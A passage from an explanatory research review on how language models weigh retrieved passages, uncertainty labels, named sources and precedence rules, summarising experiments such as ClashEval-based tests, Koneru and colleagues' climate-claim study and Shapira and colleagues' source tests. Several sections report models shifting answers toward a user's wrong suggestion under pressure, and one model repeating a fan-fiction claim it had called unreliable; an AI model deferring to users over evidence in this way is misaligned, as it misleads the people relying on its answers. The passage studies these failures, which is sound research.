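In *Can LLMs Take Retrieved Information with a Grain of Salt?*, Shayegh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) come closer to the developer's problem because they study retrieved text with some degree of certainty attached. They tested how well eight models adjust their responses to match that certainty, which they call "context-certainty obedience". Their questions come from *ClashEval*, a benchmark on conflicts between a model's prior knowledge and retrieved documents. It covers cases where the document is wrong and cases where the model's first answer is wrong.

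The models had trouble recalling their prior knowledge after reading an uncertain passage, misinterpreted the stated certainty, and relied too much on complex passages.

The least obvious of these problems is that a passage may interfere with recall, so a warning may not return the model to its prior knowledge. Suppose a model would say, without any summary, that Lind took office in 2022. It then reads a summary that gives 2019, with a warning that the date is doubtful. Even if the model heeds the warning, the passage may have made 2022 harder for it to produce. It might then repeat 2019, decline to answer, or give some third year. In that case, leaving the passage out would have been better than including it with an accurate warning.

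The remedy has three parts, one for each failure: reminding the model of its prior knowledge, recalibrating the stated certainty and simplifying the passage. Together, they reduced obedience errors by 25% on average without retraining.

For the news site, a reminder could be a line such as "Without this summary, you answered 2022." Recalibration could mean adjusting a figure to offset a known bias. For example, if a model treats 60% as though it were 70%, a developer who means 70% could write 60%. Simplification could reduce a paragraph about Lind's career to "Lind took office in 2019."

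Earlier experiments suggest two risks. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer, so a reminder may lead a model to keep wrong answers as well as right ones. Models that rewrite text also often make it more or less certain than the original, so a developer who uses a model to simplify a passage should state the certainty separately, outside the part that the model rewrites.

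A model that obeys an uncertainty label also isn't necessarily relying on the source appropriately. Suppose a passage answers a yes-or-no question with 60% certainty, and the model assigns 90% probability to the opposite answer. If 60% is the source's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the passage's answer a probability of about 14%, and the model should keep its own answer. But if 60% is someone's final estimate, based on all the information the model has and more, the model should adopt it. The phrase "60% certain" could mean either. If the label is wrong, a perfectly obedient model will make the mistakes that the label implies. A test of obedience can therefore show whether a model uses a label, but showing whether it should use the label requires a comparison with the source's actual accuracy.

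Some systems are designed not to use the model's prior knowledge. *I Don't Know* (2026) compares ordinary retrieval with three certainty-aware versions on 30 questions, each tested with relevant, incomplete and irrelevant text. The aim is for a system to express uncertainty only where appropriate. When asked which holiday is related to the goddess Eostre and given irrelevant text, the ordinary system answered Easter from general knowledge, without being instructed to use it. The certainty-aware versions kept more strictly to the documents and did not use the model's own knowledge. This suits users who want only what the documents support, but others would miss the correct answer about Eostre.

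### Real caveats and a user who disagrees

Scientific assessments contain long, careful statements of uncertainty that weren't written for language models. For each key message, the US National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires, describes the evidence, major uncertainties and research gaps, and explains the authors' confidence. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) used this material to test how models respond when a user disputes the evidence.

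They divided the key messages of the fourth and fifth assessments into 770 claims and asked 19 open models to choose the confidence level of each (very high, high, medium or low). Each model received the claim alone or with one, two or all three of the supporting texts, added in the order above. The request was either neutral or included pressure from a user who preferred a wrong level and either stated a belief, questioned the rating or appealed to the authority of other researchers. The user's preferred level was always the end of the scale farther from the correct one. The four amounts of text and four kinds of request made 16 conditions.

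Four models scored as follows under the appeal to authority.

| Model | Claim alone | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Confidence statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Koneru and colleagues suggest that uncertainty statements alone may make it easier for a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour, and that the confidence statement keeps the model to the authors' assessment. If so, a developer's honest list of weaknesses can do harm unless it comes with an overall judgement.

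The results for research gaps support this only modestly. Gemma-3-12B scored 15.2 points lower on the version with research gaps than on the claim alone, but 10.3 points of that drop came when the researchers added the evidence, before adding the gaps. Adding the gaps lowered its score by another 4.9 points, or about 38 of the 770 claims. The gaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by a similar amount and Mistral-7B's by about half as much, while Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly. Most of Gemma's decline must therefore have a cause other than the gaps. One candidate is length, since the evidence descriptions average more than 2,200 characters and the experiment had no condition with neutral text of the same length.

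Without pressure from a user, adding more of the assessment usually improved accuracy, so the caveats did not generally lead models to underrate the claims. The harm appeared in some models when a user was already arguing for a different answer.

The direction of the errors supports the view that these models moved towards the user's suggestion. Koneru and colleagues also used the ranked probability score, which penalises a wrong answer more the further it is from the right level. If the right level is "high", a model that puts all its probability on "medium" scores 1, and one that puts it all on "low" scores 2, which is worse. Under the appeal to authority, Gemma-3-12B's score worsened when it received the evidence, and again with the gaps. Its errors moved further from the right level, as one would expect if it was giving more weight to the user's extreme suggestion. A model that had only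 become more cautious might have moved one step down the scale.

### What the confidence statement proves

The recovery in the last column is weak evidence that explaining uncertainty helps a model weigh it. The confidence statement gives the authors' confidence in the assessment's standard terms, and the model must answer in the same terms, so it can copy the level from the text without considering the evidence or the gaps. An experimenter could test whether the model is copying or weighing the uncertainty by deleting the level and keeping the authors' reasoning.

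Errors are more serious when the prompt contains the authors' own assessment, and Gemma-3-12B was still wrong on more than half of the claims in that case. Some of those errors might have occurred without pressure from the user, but Koneru and colleagues found that models still shifted towards the user's answer when the prompt included the full text.

Some scores are also misleading because the correct answer was so often "high". It was the right level for 53.9% of the claims, so a program that always answered "high" would have beaten Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B in every column of the table. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% on the claims alone, both with a neutral request and under the appeal to authority. This doesn't show that it resists pressure, since it would get almost the same score by answering "high" every time.

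At the other extreme, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B got none of the 770 claims right when given the claim alone with an appeal to authority. Random guessing would get about a quarter of them right, so the user's statement must have had a strong effect. Gemma-3-4B's answers also showed little uncertainty. Koneru and colleagues measured the variance of each model's probability distribution over the four levels. An even split between two neighbouring levels would give a variance of 0.25, but Gemma-3-4B's variance stayed between 0.07 and 0.09 in every condition. A developer who monitored only this model's apparent certainty would not have seen that it had changed its answer to agree with the user.

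A model that answers "low" may be following the user's instruction rather than giving the user's claim too much credit. Each example prompt ends with "Please rate it accordingly," and users normally have the authority to decide what a model should write. Running the prompts without that sentence would distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of the lower ratings can also be defended as reasonable, but only to a limited extent, because the assessment rates only 13 of the 770 claims "low". The system prompt defined "low" as inconclusive evidence, with limited sources or inconsistent findings, and an account of research gaps tends to describe these problems. The assessment's ratings reflect those gaps weighed against everything else, but a model with only part of the text had to guess the result.

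The models were small by current standards, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and came from older families. Larger models within a family were not consistently more resistant, so it is hard to predict from these results how leading models would behave. The best evidence that size helps is that Qwen2.5-32B reached 66.5% under the appeal to authority with the full text, compared with 56.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model's score was still far from perfect, even though the prompt contained the answer.

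### Assertive wording

Most documents don't state how certain they are, but their tone may still affect a model. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compares the effects of plain and more assertive contexts on Pythia, a family of small research models. Assertive contexts tended to be more persuasive for closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, but not for open ones. The effect was largest in models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The paper suggests this may be because smaller models are worse at using context of any kind and larger ones have stronger prior knowledge.

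The experiment also compared plain contexts with negated ones. Negation sometimes changed how persuasive a context was, but not in a consistent direction, and the smallest model was the most sensitive to it. The human findings on "unlikely" may therefore not apply to language models. A negative phrase may affect a model in one question format but not in another.

If writers who sound sure are right more often, a model should give their claims more weight. But when an experimenter changes only the tone of a claim, the assertive version is no more likely to be true. A model that still gives it more weight is relying on a pattern that may have held in its training data but does not hold in the experiment.

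The results also depend on how an experiment measures persuasion. After reading the summary, a model might raise the probability of 2019 from 5% to 45% and still answer 2022, so the adoption rate would show no effect. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, propose a "targeted persuasion score" that would detect the change. It measures how far the context moves the model's probabilities for all answers towards a chosen target. The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which can be understood as the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between answers.

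Such a score would help compare warnings, because two warnings with the same adoption rate might affect the model's confidence differently. Chen, Qian and colleagues similarly point out in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* that accuracy alone does not show how the context shaped an answer. One model might take the right year from the document while another already knew it, and the two would respond very differently to the next document, which might be wrong.

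Results from short, controlled contexts may not carry over to real documents. On a real web page, an assertive tone is accompanied by other features, such as the page's length, detail, subject and author's knowledge, which could outweigh the tone or cancel its effect. Comparing hedged pages with unhedged ones would not isolate the effect of hedging, because people hedge more about difficult subjects, where models also make more errors. A better test would change only the hedges in real pages. The climate experiment uses real text but lacks this control, since each supporting text adds new facts as well as expressions of doubt.

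### Neglect, deference and results that fit either

An experiment can show neglect or deference only if it establishes how much weight the source deserved. Few of these experiments do.

| Result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail to confirm a user's belief in a false claim (Nguyen and Salim) | Neglect | The user's statement is nearly conclusive evidence of the user's belief |
| Models choose the user's level when the prompt contains the authors' level (Koneru and colleagues) | Probably deference to the user | The assessment gives the answer, but the user also asks for a particular rating |
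| Models overtrust complex passages (Shayegh and colleagues) | Deference | They rely on the passage more than its stated certainty supports |
| Models lose prior knowledge after an uncertain passage (Shayegh and colleagues) | Cannot tell | A model that loses its own answer may repeat the passage or reject it |
| Models misinterpret stated certainty (Shayegh and colleagues) | Cannot tell | A misreading can make the passage seem too reliable or too unreliable |
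| Words of certainty reduce accuracy (Zhou and colleagues) | Cannot tell | The prompt contains no claim from a source |
| Assertive contexts persuade more on closed questions (*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*) | Cannot tell | Persuasion alone does not show whether the context deserved the weight |

The conclusion that models relied too much on complex passages assumes that the stated certainty was accurate. If the passages were more reliable than their labels indicated, relying on them more would have been correct.

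A developer who writes "This may be inaccurate" above a summary that is nearly always right risks making the model ignore correct information. None of these results isolates that effect. The neglect in the table comes from confusion about the task, and the climate caveats did harm when a user was also arguing for the wrong answer. To measure the warning's effect, an experimenter would have to add it to summaries of known accuracy, change nothing else, and count how many correct items the model stops using. The same experiment could replace the warning with the summary's measured accuracy.

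## Experiments that name the source or state its accuracy

A source label or a stated accuracy gives a model more information about a source than a hedge such as "This may be inaccurate", and an experimenter can change either without changing the claim. In these experiments, models give more weight to more reliable sources, but the weight also depends on factors unrelated to reliability, such as how many times a claim appears in the prompt.

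### One wrong answer, many sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They kept the questions a model answered correctly and added a sentence in favour of a wrong option, which another model had picked as the most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a textbook or similar reference, or several independent sources. In some trials the answer came from a lookup tool that the model called, and in others from an unnamed source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%.

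Models changed some answers in response to every kind of source. Experts and reference works had far more effect than the user, and the user had somewhat more effect than a friend or stranger. Models also adopted answers more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. Lookup results were especially influential, but most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user said that a tool had returned the answer. A user who invents a lookup result can therefore expect it to influence most models about as much as a real one.

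When the user and a professor backed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer sided more often with the professor. This is hard to explain if the main cause is a tendency to please the user. In another test, the prompt said either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and that only correctness counted. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. A separate task with points at stake showed that the models could use information about who would see the answer. Still, a habit of agreeing learned in training might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

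### Less deference, more neglect

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often each model adopted an answer from the user and from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 followed the user in 21% of cases and the trustworthy source in 27%. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user in 78% of cases and the trustworthy source in 98%.

In this comparison, the suggested answer was right on half of the questions, those the model had first answered wrongly. A model that accepted every right suggestion and no wrong ones would therefore have an adoption rate of 50%. Opus 5 adopted 27% of the trustworthy source's suggestions, so it accepted at most 54% of the corrections. Sonnet 5 adopted 98%, so it accepted at least 96% of the errors. Opus 5 looks much better if the models are judged only on their deference to users.

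There is other evidence that Opus 5 is slow to update. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far evidence about scientific hypotheses moved models towards the truth. After 16 pieces of evidence, Opus 5's odds on the true outcome had grown by a factor of about 1.4 on average, the least of any model tested. A version of Qwen3 moved most, by a factor of about 2.7. However, a model may move little because it already knows much of what the evidence shows, so a small movement doesn't always mean the model neglected the evidence.

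Differences between models could simply reflect how sure each one is of its answers, so Shapira and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour of individual models. They used two system prompts against sycophancy, the tendency to defer too much to users. In one, they instructed the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, and in the other, to treat such claims as hypotheses. Both prompts mentioned only the user, but they reduced adoption of answers from trustworthy sources as well as deference to users. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two small open models, where the researchers also tried adjusting internal activity directly.

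The first prompt also made the small models less accurate on TriviaQA questions, which contained no claim from a user. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 37.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 39.6% to 22.4%. Some of the drop may be due to more guarded answers. A developer who adds a general warning about one source should therefore also test questions that include nothing from that source.

### How much of the adoption was warranted?

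Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight each source should have received, but the stated-accuracy trials allow a partial answer. A model should switch only when the source is more likely to be right than its own answer. A source with 20% accuracy would seldom be more likely to be right on questions the model can answer, so most adoption at 20% is probably deference. At 90%, the model should switch whenever it is less than 90% sure, which could be the case for many hard questions, including some it first answered correctly.

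By this standard, Sonnet 5's 98% is easier to defend than its 78%. A standard textbook probably is more reliable than the model on many of these questions, and nothing in the prompt indicated that half of the suggestions were wrong. A user's unsupported belief is much weaker evidence. Opus 5's 27% looks too low unless the model was almost certain of most of its answers, including the wrong ones.

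For the two small models, the researchers also measured changes in log odds, which allow a rough estimate of how much weight the models gave the user. When the user asserted a wrong answer, Llama's log odds moved 86% as far as they did for a reliable source, and Qwen's moved 66% as far. Suppose we treat the reliable source as 90% accurate, which on a four-option question would multiply the odds of its answer by 27. Scaling that change in log odds by each model's percentage, Llama's response would fit a user who is right about 85% of the time, and Qwen's a user who is right about 74% of the time. Those accuracies aren't absurd for questions about school science and common sense, but the user had given the models no reason to assume them.

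### Removing weights that support deference

If the same parts of a model support both deference and useful updating, removing either behavior will tend to damage the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which a user had persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. They then estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of those responses. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and, from the rest, set to zero the 1,000 with the largest estimated reductions.

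On new questions, this lowered the rate of yielding to the user from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. Zeroing random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and general abilities stayed close to their original levels. The models also became less responsive to claims from outside sources, although no such claims were used to select the weights. The table gives the average movement in log odds towards the asserted answer.

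| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Llama's response to correct claims from the reliable source fell by 53%, more than its response to wrong claims from the user, which fell by 35%. Qwen did better, with drops of 25% and 42% respectively, but its loss of response to correct claims was still substantial.

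The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the weights chosen this way, 39% matched the original set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. A selection based on plain factual recall matched only about 1%, while repeating the original selection with new examples matched 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but most of the selected weights differ, so training might be able to reduce one behaviour without the other.

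It is less clear whether the shared weights help the model judge a claim or just help it copy an asserted answer. Llama's results give some support to copying. When a reliable source cast doubt on the model's answer without naming an alternative, pruning reduced the movement by about 14%, far less than when a source asserted an answer. In Qwen, pruning reduced the movement substantially in both cases. Neither result shows how much the behaviours rely on the same weights in Opus 5 or other frontier models.

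### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence before giving it advice, so their experiment can show more directly whether a model gives a stated accuracy the right weight. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose a city's latitude from two options, then told it another model's answer and accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could set both.

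When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched in 85.0% of trials where the advice contradicted that answer. The switch rate changed sharply at a threshold in Gemma's initial confidence, and this threshold was higher when the advice was more accurate.

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched | Threshold under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
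| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 96% | 70% |

The first row shows deference most clearly, because the prompt said that 50% was random chance. Without any advice, Gemma changed only about one in eight answers, judging by the reported averages.

Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence about 1.1 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, compared with 2.58 times for contradicting advice. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this difference, since it should make a model overweight supporting advice too.

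When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched after contradictory advice in only 39.2% of trials. It gave the advice slightly too little weight, ending up about 9 percentage points more confident in its first answer than an ideal Bayesian observer would be. When the answer was hidden, it gave the same advice far too much weight and ended up 30 points less confident than the ideal observer.

Simple copying does not explain why Gemma tends to keep its first answer. On an easy question about which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. The tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, with Gemma changing the answer in 33.2% of trials, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). A developer who wants a draft checked against new evidence may get a fairer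 check from a model that doesn't see the draft as its own.

GPT-4o also had both biases, but DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice at all. These models are much older than Opus 5. Opus 5 resists correction, which is nearly the opposite of Gemma's overreaction. A developer can't assume that another model will make either error.

A stated accuracy should also affect how easily later evidence changes a model's belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave open models beliefs about a coin in several ways. In one, a source with a stated accuracy of 95% or 55% reported the chance of heads. The models then saw new tosses, and the researchers calculated how many tosses the original belief was worth. The result depended on which question they asked the models. With one question, no amount of new evidence moved a belief taken from a reported chance. With another, which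 should have had the same answer, the belief was worth 54 tosses.

The form of the evidence also affected how much weight models gave it. A written count of 64 earlier tosses carried as much weight as between 9 and 151 new tosses, depending on the model. When the models first wrote the counts into the context while reasoning, that range narrowed to between 58 and 67. In the news site example, a model could correctly accept the summary's report about Peter Holm and still respond badly the next day to news that he has left office.

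### When two sources disagree

A search often returns two documents that contradict each other on a subject the model knows nothing about. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, simulated this with invented people, organisations, buildings and events. They made 7,440 pairs of equally plausible tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and tested 13 open models from four families. They recorded the probability of each answer with and without source names. They also reversed the order of the tables to cancel out any preference for the first or second table.

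Models preferred a table with any source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people and social media users). Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

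This ranking is a reasonable default when a model has no other information. But the experiment doesn't establish how much more reliable a government agency is than a newspaper, so it can't show whether the preference is too strong or too weak. Schuster and colleagues also note that institutions can serve private interests and that an individual with relevant experience may be the better source.

Repeating a table reversed the models' ranking of the sources, but naming a second source for the same table had little effect. The researchers gave the models one table from a government agency and one from a social media user, then added a copy of the second table under another user's name. This moved the models' preference by 34 percentage points on average, and all 13 then favoured social media. When the copy had the same user's name, and so added no evidence, the preference moved by 30 points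 and again favoured social media. When the researchers instead listed both users above a single table, the preference moved by only 6 points and still favoured the government agency.

This deference has a clear cause, and ordinary searches can easily produce it. Ten websites may reprint one agency's mistaken report, and the model will see the mistake ten times. Removing exact duplicates would help, but real articles usually differ in wording, and some that look alike come from independent reporting.

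An instruction to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when the table appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a table without a source competed with a government table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

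Source labels had little effect on whether models declined to answer. The researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which is the right choice when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source. Seven of the 13 models gave it less than 5% probability both with and without labels. Labels lowered the probability from 59.4% to 45.8% in Qwen2.5-32B but raised it from 46.2% to 55.9% in Qwen2.5-14B.

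### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models act on their own judgements of sources. They generated documents about fictional subjects in the style of sites such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction archive, labelled each with a web address, and prompted models to disregard untrustworthy sources. In one task, the only relevant document was a bad one and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In another, a good and a bad document disagreed. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using the bad document. The table gives error rates with fan fiction as the bad source and Britannica, where present, as the good one.

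| Model | Bad source alone | Conflicting sources | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

All the models could identify the better sources when asked. The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were also good at using source quality to choose between documents that disagreed. They were much worse at leaving out an unreliable document's claim when nothing contradicted it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

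A model that follows whichever source is more likely to be right can still make these errors. It has no information about a fictional agency's budget, so even a poor source is more likely to be right than its own guess. To answer "I don't know", it also needs a threshold of reliability below which it won't state a claim as fact. Outside the test, a model could often report the claim and name the source, which would let the user judge the claim.

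The test also found that a model can neglect a source's reliability. Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters answer 24% of the time, mostly because it declined to answer. When the researchers asked for an explanation, it typically cited the conflict between the articles but described Reuters as more trustworthy.

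Asking a model to judge credibility first may not close this gap. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed the trustworthiness of documents before revising its answers, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The models in the SMeL experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well make fewer errors, but the results still show that a model's correct ranking of sources is weak evidence that it will use them correctly.

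### Training and attention methods

Several research groups have tried to change how models use credibility information instead of relying on the prompt. In an early example, *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) put a high, medium or low credibility label before each document. The labels improved ChatGPT's score on six of seven tests, but Llama-2-70B's score on a test with fake news fell from 43.0% to 27.9%. Pan and colleagues describe existing models as having limited sensitivity to such labels, but these results are more mixed.

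They then trained models on about 15,000 examples that paired each answer with an explanation referring to the labels. On the fake news test, their model based on Mistral-7B scored 61.3%, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary Mistral model that received the same labels. Label quality limited the gains. On three other tests, replacing automatic labels with correct ones raised a trained model's average from 46.6% to 61.0%.

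In five of this work's seven tests, the "credibility" labels recorded how relevant a document was to the question, in one they also reflected its age, and they depended on the source only in the fake news test. A single label combines even more than the two ratings that NATO's code keeps separate, and the label "low" doesn't show a model whether a document is false, old or irrelevant.

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) changes a language model's attention without further training. The model's attention heads control how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. *CrAM* used 100 example questions to find the heads that contributed most to wrong answers from misleading documents. It then rescaled the documents' credibility scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, and multiplied the attention on each document in those heads by its score.

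With four good documents, Llama3-8B answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Adding one misleading document lowered this to 36.8%. Stating the credibility scores in the prompt raised it to 53.5%, while changing the model's attention raised it to 64.4%. For Llama2-13B, stating the scores lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 23.1%, while changing the model's attention raised it to 59.9%.

These results come from a test with perfect scores, 10 for each good document and 1 for the bad one. Rescaling changed the bad document's score to 0, so the selected heads gave it no attention. The test therefore shows that the method can suppress a source known to be bad, but not that it can give a fairly good source moderate weight. If every other source were right 95% of the time, the same formula would suppress one that was right 90% of the time.

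A later method, *CrEst* (2025), estimates credibility through weak supervision (learning from indirect or imperfect labels) and adjusts attention to match. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its source type, so a clinical guideline can rank above an AI-generated post on the same subject. This method is simple to inspect, but a correct document from a poorly rated source type may never reach the model.

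*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a system that lets a model consult six others and records which of their answers later prove correct. From this record, the system estimates how reliable each adviser is on questions like the current one and reduces attention to the weaker advisers. It also estimates the model's own accuracy and decides whether to consult anyone.

That last decision is necessary because the attention method only compares advisers with one another. The best adviser keeps its full influence even when all of them are bad. The system therefore consults only if the best adviser's estimated reliability, *T*, is high enough:

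*T* ≥ *δ* ÷ (*ρ* + *δ* − *κ*)

Here *κ* is the model's accuracy without advice, *ρ* is its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and *δ* is the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. If these are 70%, 90% and 20 points, the threshold is 50%. If *κ* is 80% instead, the threshold rises to 67%. This formula accounts for the model's mistakes in using advice, which the simple comparison of source and model does not.

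The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on the harder group of tests as the researchers replaced more of the advice with wrong answers.

| | No replacements | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy with all advice in the prompt | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted | 90% | 76% | 21% |

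A version that adjusted attention but always consulted the advice fell below the model's unaided accuracy when most of the advice was wrong. The full system stayed above the unaided accuracy throughout, so it avoided much of the deference while still using good advice. The system needs some checked answers, though Feng and colleagues report that even sparse checks produce useful estimates. The news site's editors already check a sample of past summaries. If they sorted the results by subject, they could estimate separately how often the summary is right about resignations and about appointment dates.

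## Experiments with precedence rules

Editors who know how often a summary is right about resignations and about appointment dates can compare those figures with the model's own accuracy on each subject. The developer can then put only the resulting precedence rule in the prompt, telling the model to follow the summary on resignations and rely on its training for appointment dates. The model only has to recognise which part of the rule applies and follow it.

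Experiments show that many models follow simple precedence rules well, but they give much less evidence about whether the rules make answers more accurate. No published experiment appears to compare a hedge with a rule on the same questions while keeping everything else fixed.

### What each kind of rule requires

| Rule | Example | What the model must know |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, for the document | "Answer only from the summary." | What the summary states |
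| Absolute, for prior knowledge | "Answer from your own knowledge, not the summary." | What it would have answered without the summary |
| Conditional on date or subject | "For events after May 2026, follow the summary." | When the event happened, or what subject it belongs to |
| Conditional on confidence | "Follow the summary unless you are sure it is wrong." | How likely its own answer is to be right |
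| Abstention | "If the summary is not reliable enough, say you don't know." | Whether the evidence meets some standard |

An absolute rule is the easiest to apply, but it is best only when one source is better on every question. A rule about dates or subjects can use each source where it is stronger, if the developer has correctly identified where that is. A rule about confidence states the comparison of *s* and *p* in words, so it fails if the model misjudges its own accuracy, as Gemma 3 12B does. An abstention rule needs a standard of sufficient evidence, which prompts rarely state.

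Dates are only a rough guide to what a model knows. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models 3,629 questions about dated news events, first without any document. On events before the knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.1 answered 78% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 41%. On later events, six models scored between 1.3% and 10%. A rule to follow the document on recent events therefore sacrifices very little prior knowledge. But under a rule to rely on training for all earlier events, GPT-5.1 would have failed to answer 22% of the older questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 59%, even if the document contained the answer. A developer could limit the use of training to facts the model remembers clearly, but the rule would then depend on the model's confidence again.

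### Naming the winner

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested how far a rule alone can change a model's choice of source. Five models answered 100 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, and each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. One prompt told the models to answer "Based ONLY on the following document". The other told them to use their own knowledge and added that the document "may contain errors".

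Under the first prompt, every model followed the document in essentially 100% of cases. Under the second, the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.5 to 71% for DeepSeek V3. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither source. Readers can work out the full counts from the paper's separate results for obscure, middling and famous subjects.

| Model, told to use its own knowledge | Reported rate of following the document | Followed the document (of 100) | Kept its trained answer | Matched neither |
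|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The three closed models almost stopped repeating the document, but Gemini gave its trained answer less than half the time. Some of its other answers may have been refusals or new errors. Others may have been right but scored as wrong, since the scoring ignored words of fewer than six letters and could miss short surnames. Gemini's low rate also fits what Shayegh and colleagues found, that a doubtful passage can interfere with a model's recall.

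In a larger set of 450 questions, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the document about 98% to 99% of the time when given no rule. Because the instruction to use only the document matched what they already did, only the opposite instruction tested whether they would obey. A developer can change Gemini's default of following the document. Gemini followed it 96% of the time even after giving its own answer earlier in the conversation, but followed only six of 100 documents when told to use its own knowledge.

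The open models complied with the rule less often, especially on obscure subjects. DeepSeek followed the document, against the rule, on 76% of the most obscure third of the questions and 39% of the most famous third. Some of this noncompliance is understandable, because a model that hasn't learned who directed a film has only the document to use.

A model can obey an instruction perfectly and still answer inaccurately. Every document was wrong, so a model that always followed the instruction to use the document would score zero. A model that always followed the instruction to use its own knowledge would match its unaided accuracy, which on the larger set was 62% for GPT-5.5 and 40% for DeepSeek. If every document had been right, following the first instruction would have produced much higher accuracy than following the second. The second prompt also combined a rule with a hedge, so the experiment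 cannot show how much the hedge, "may contain errors", contributed.

### Persuasive passages and forceful wording

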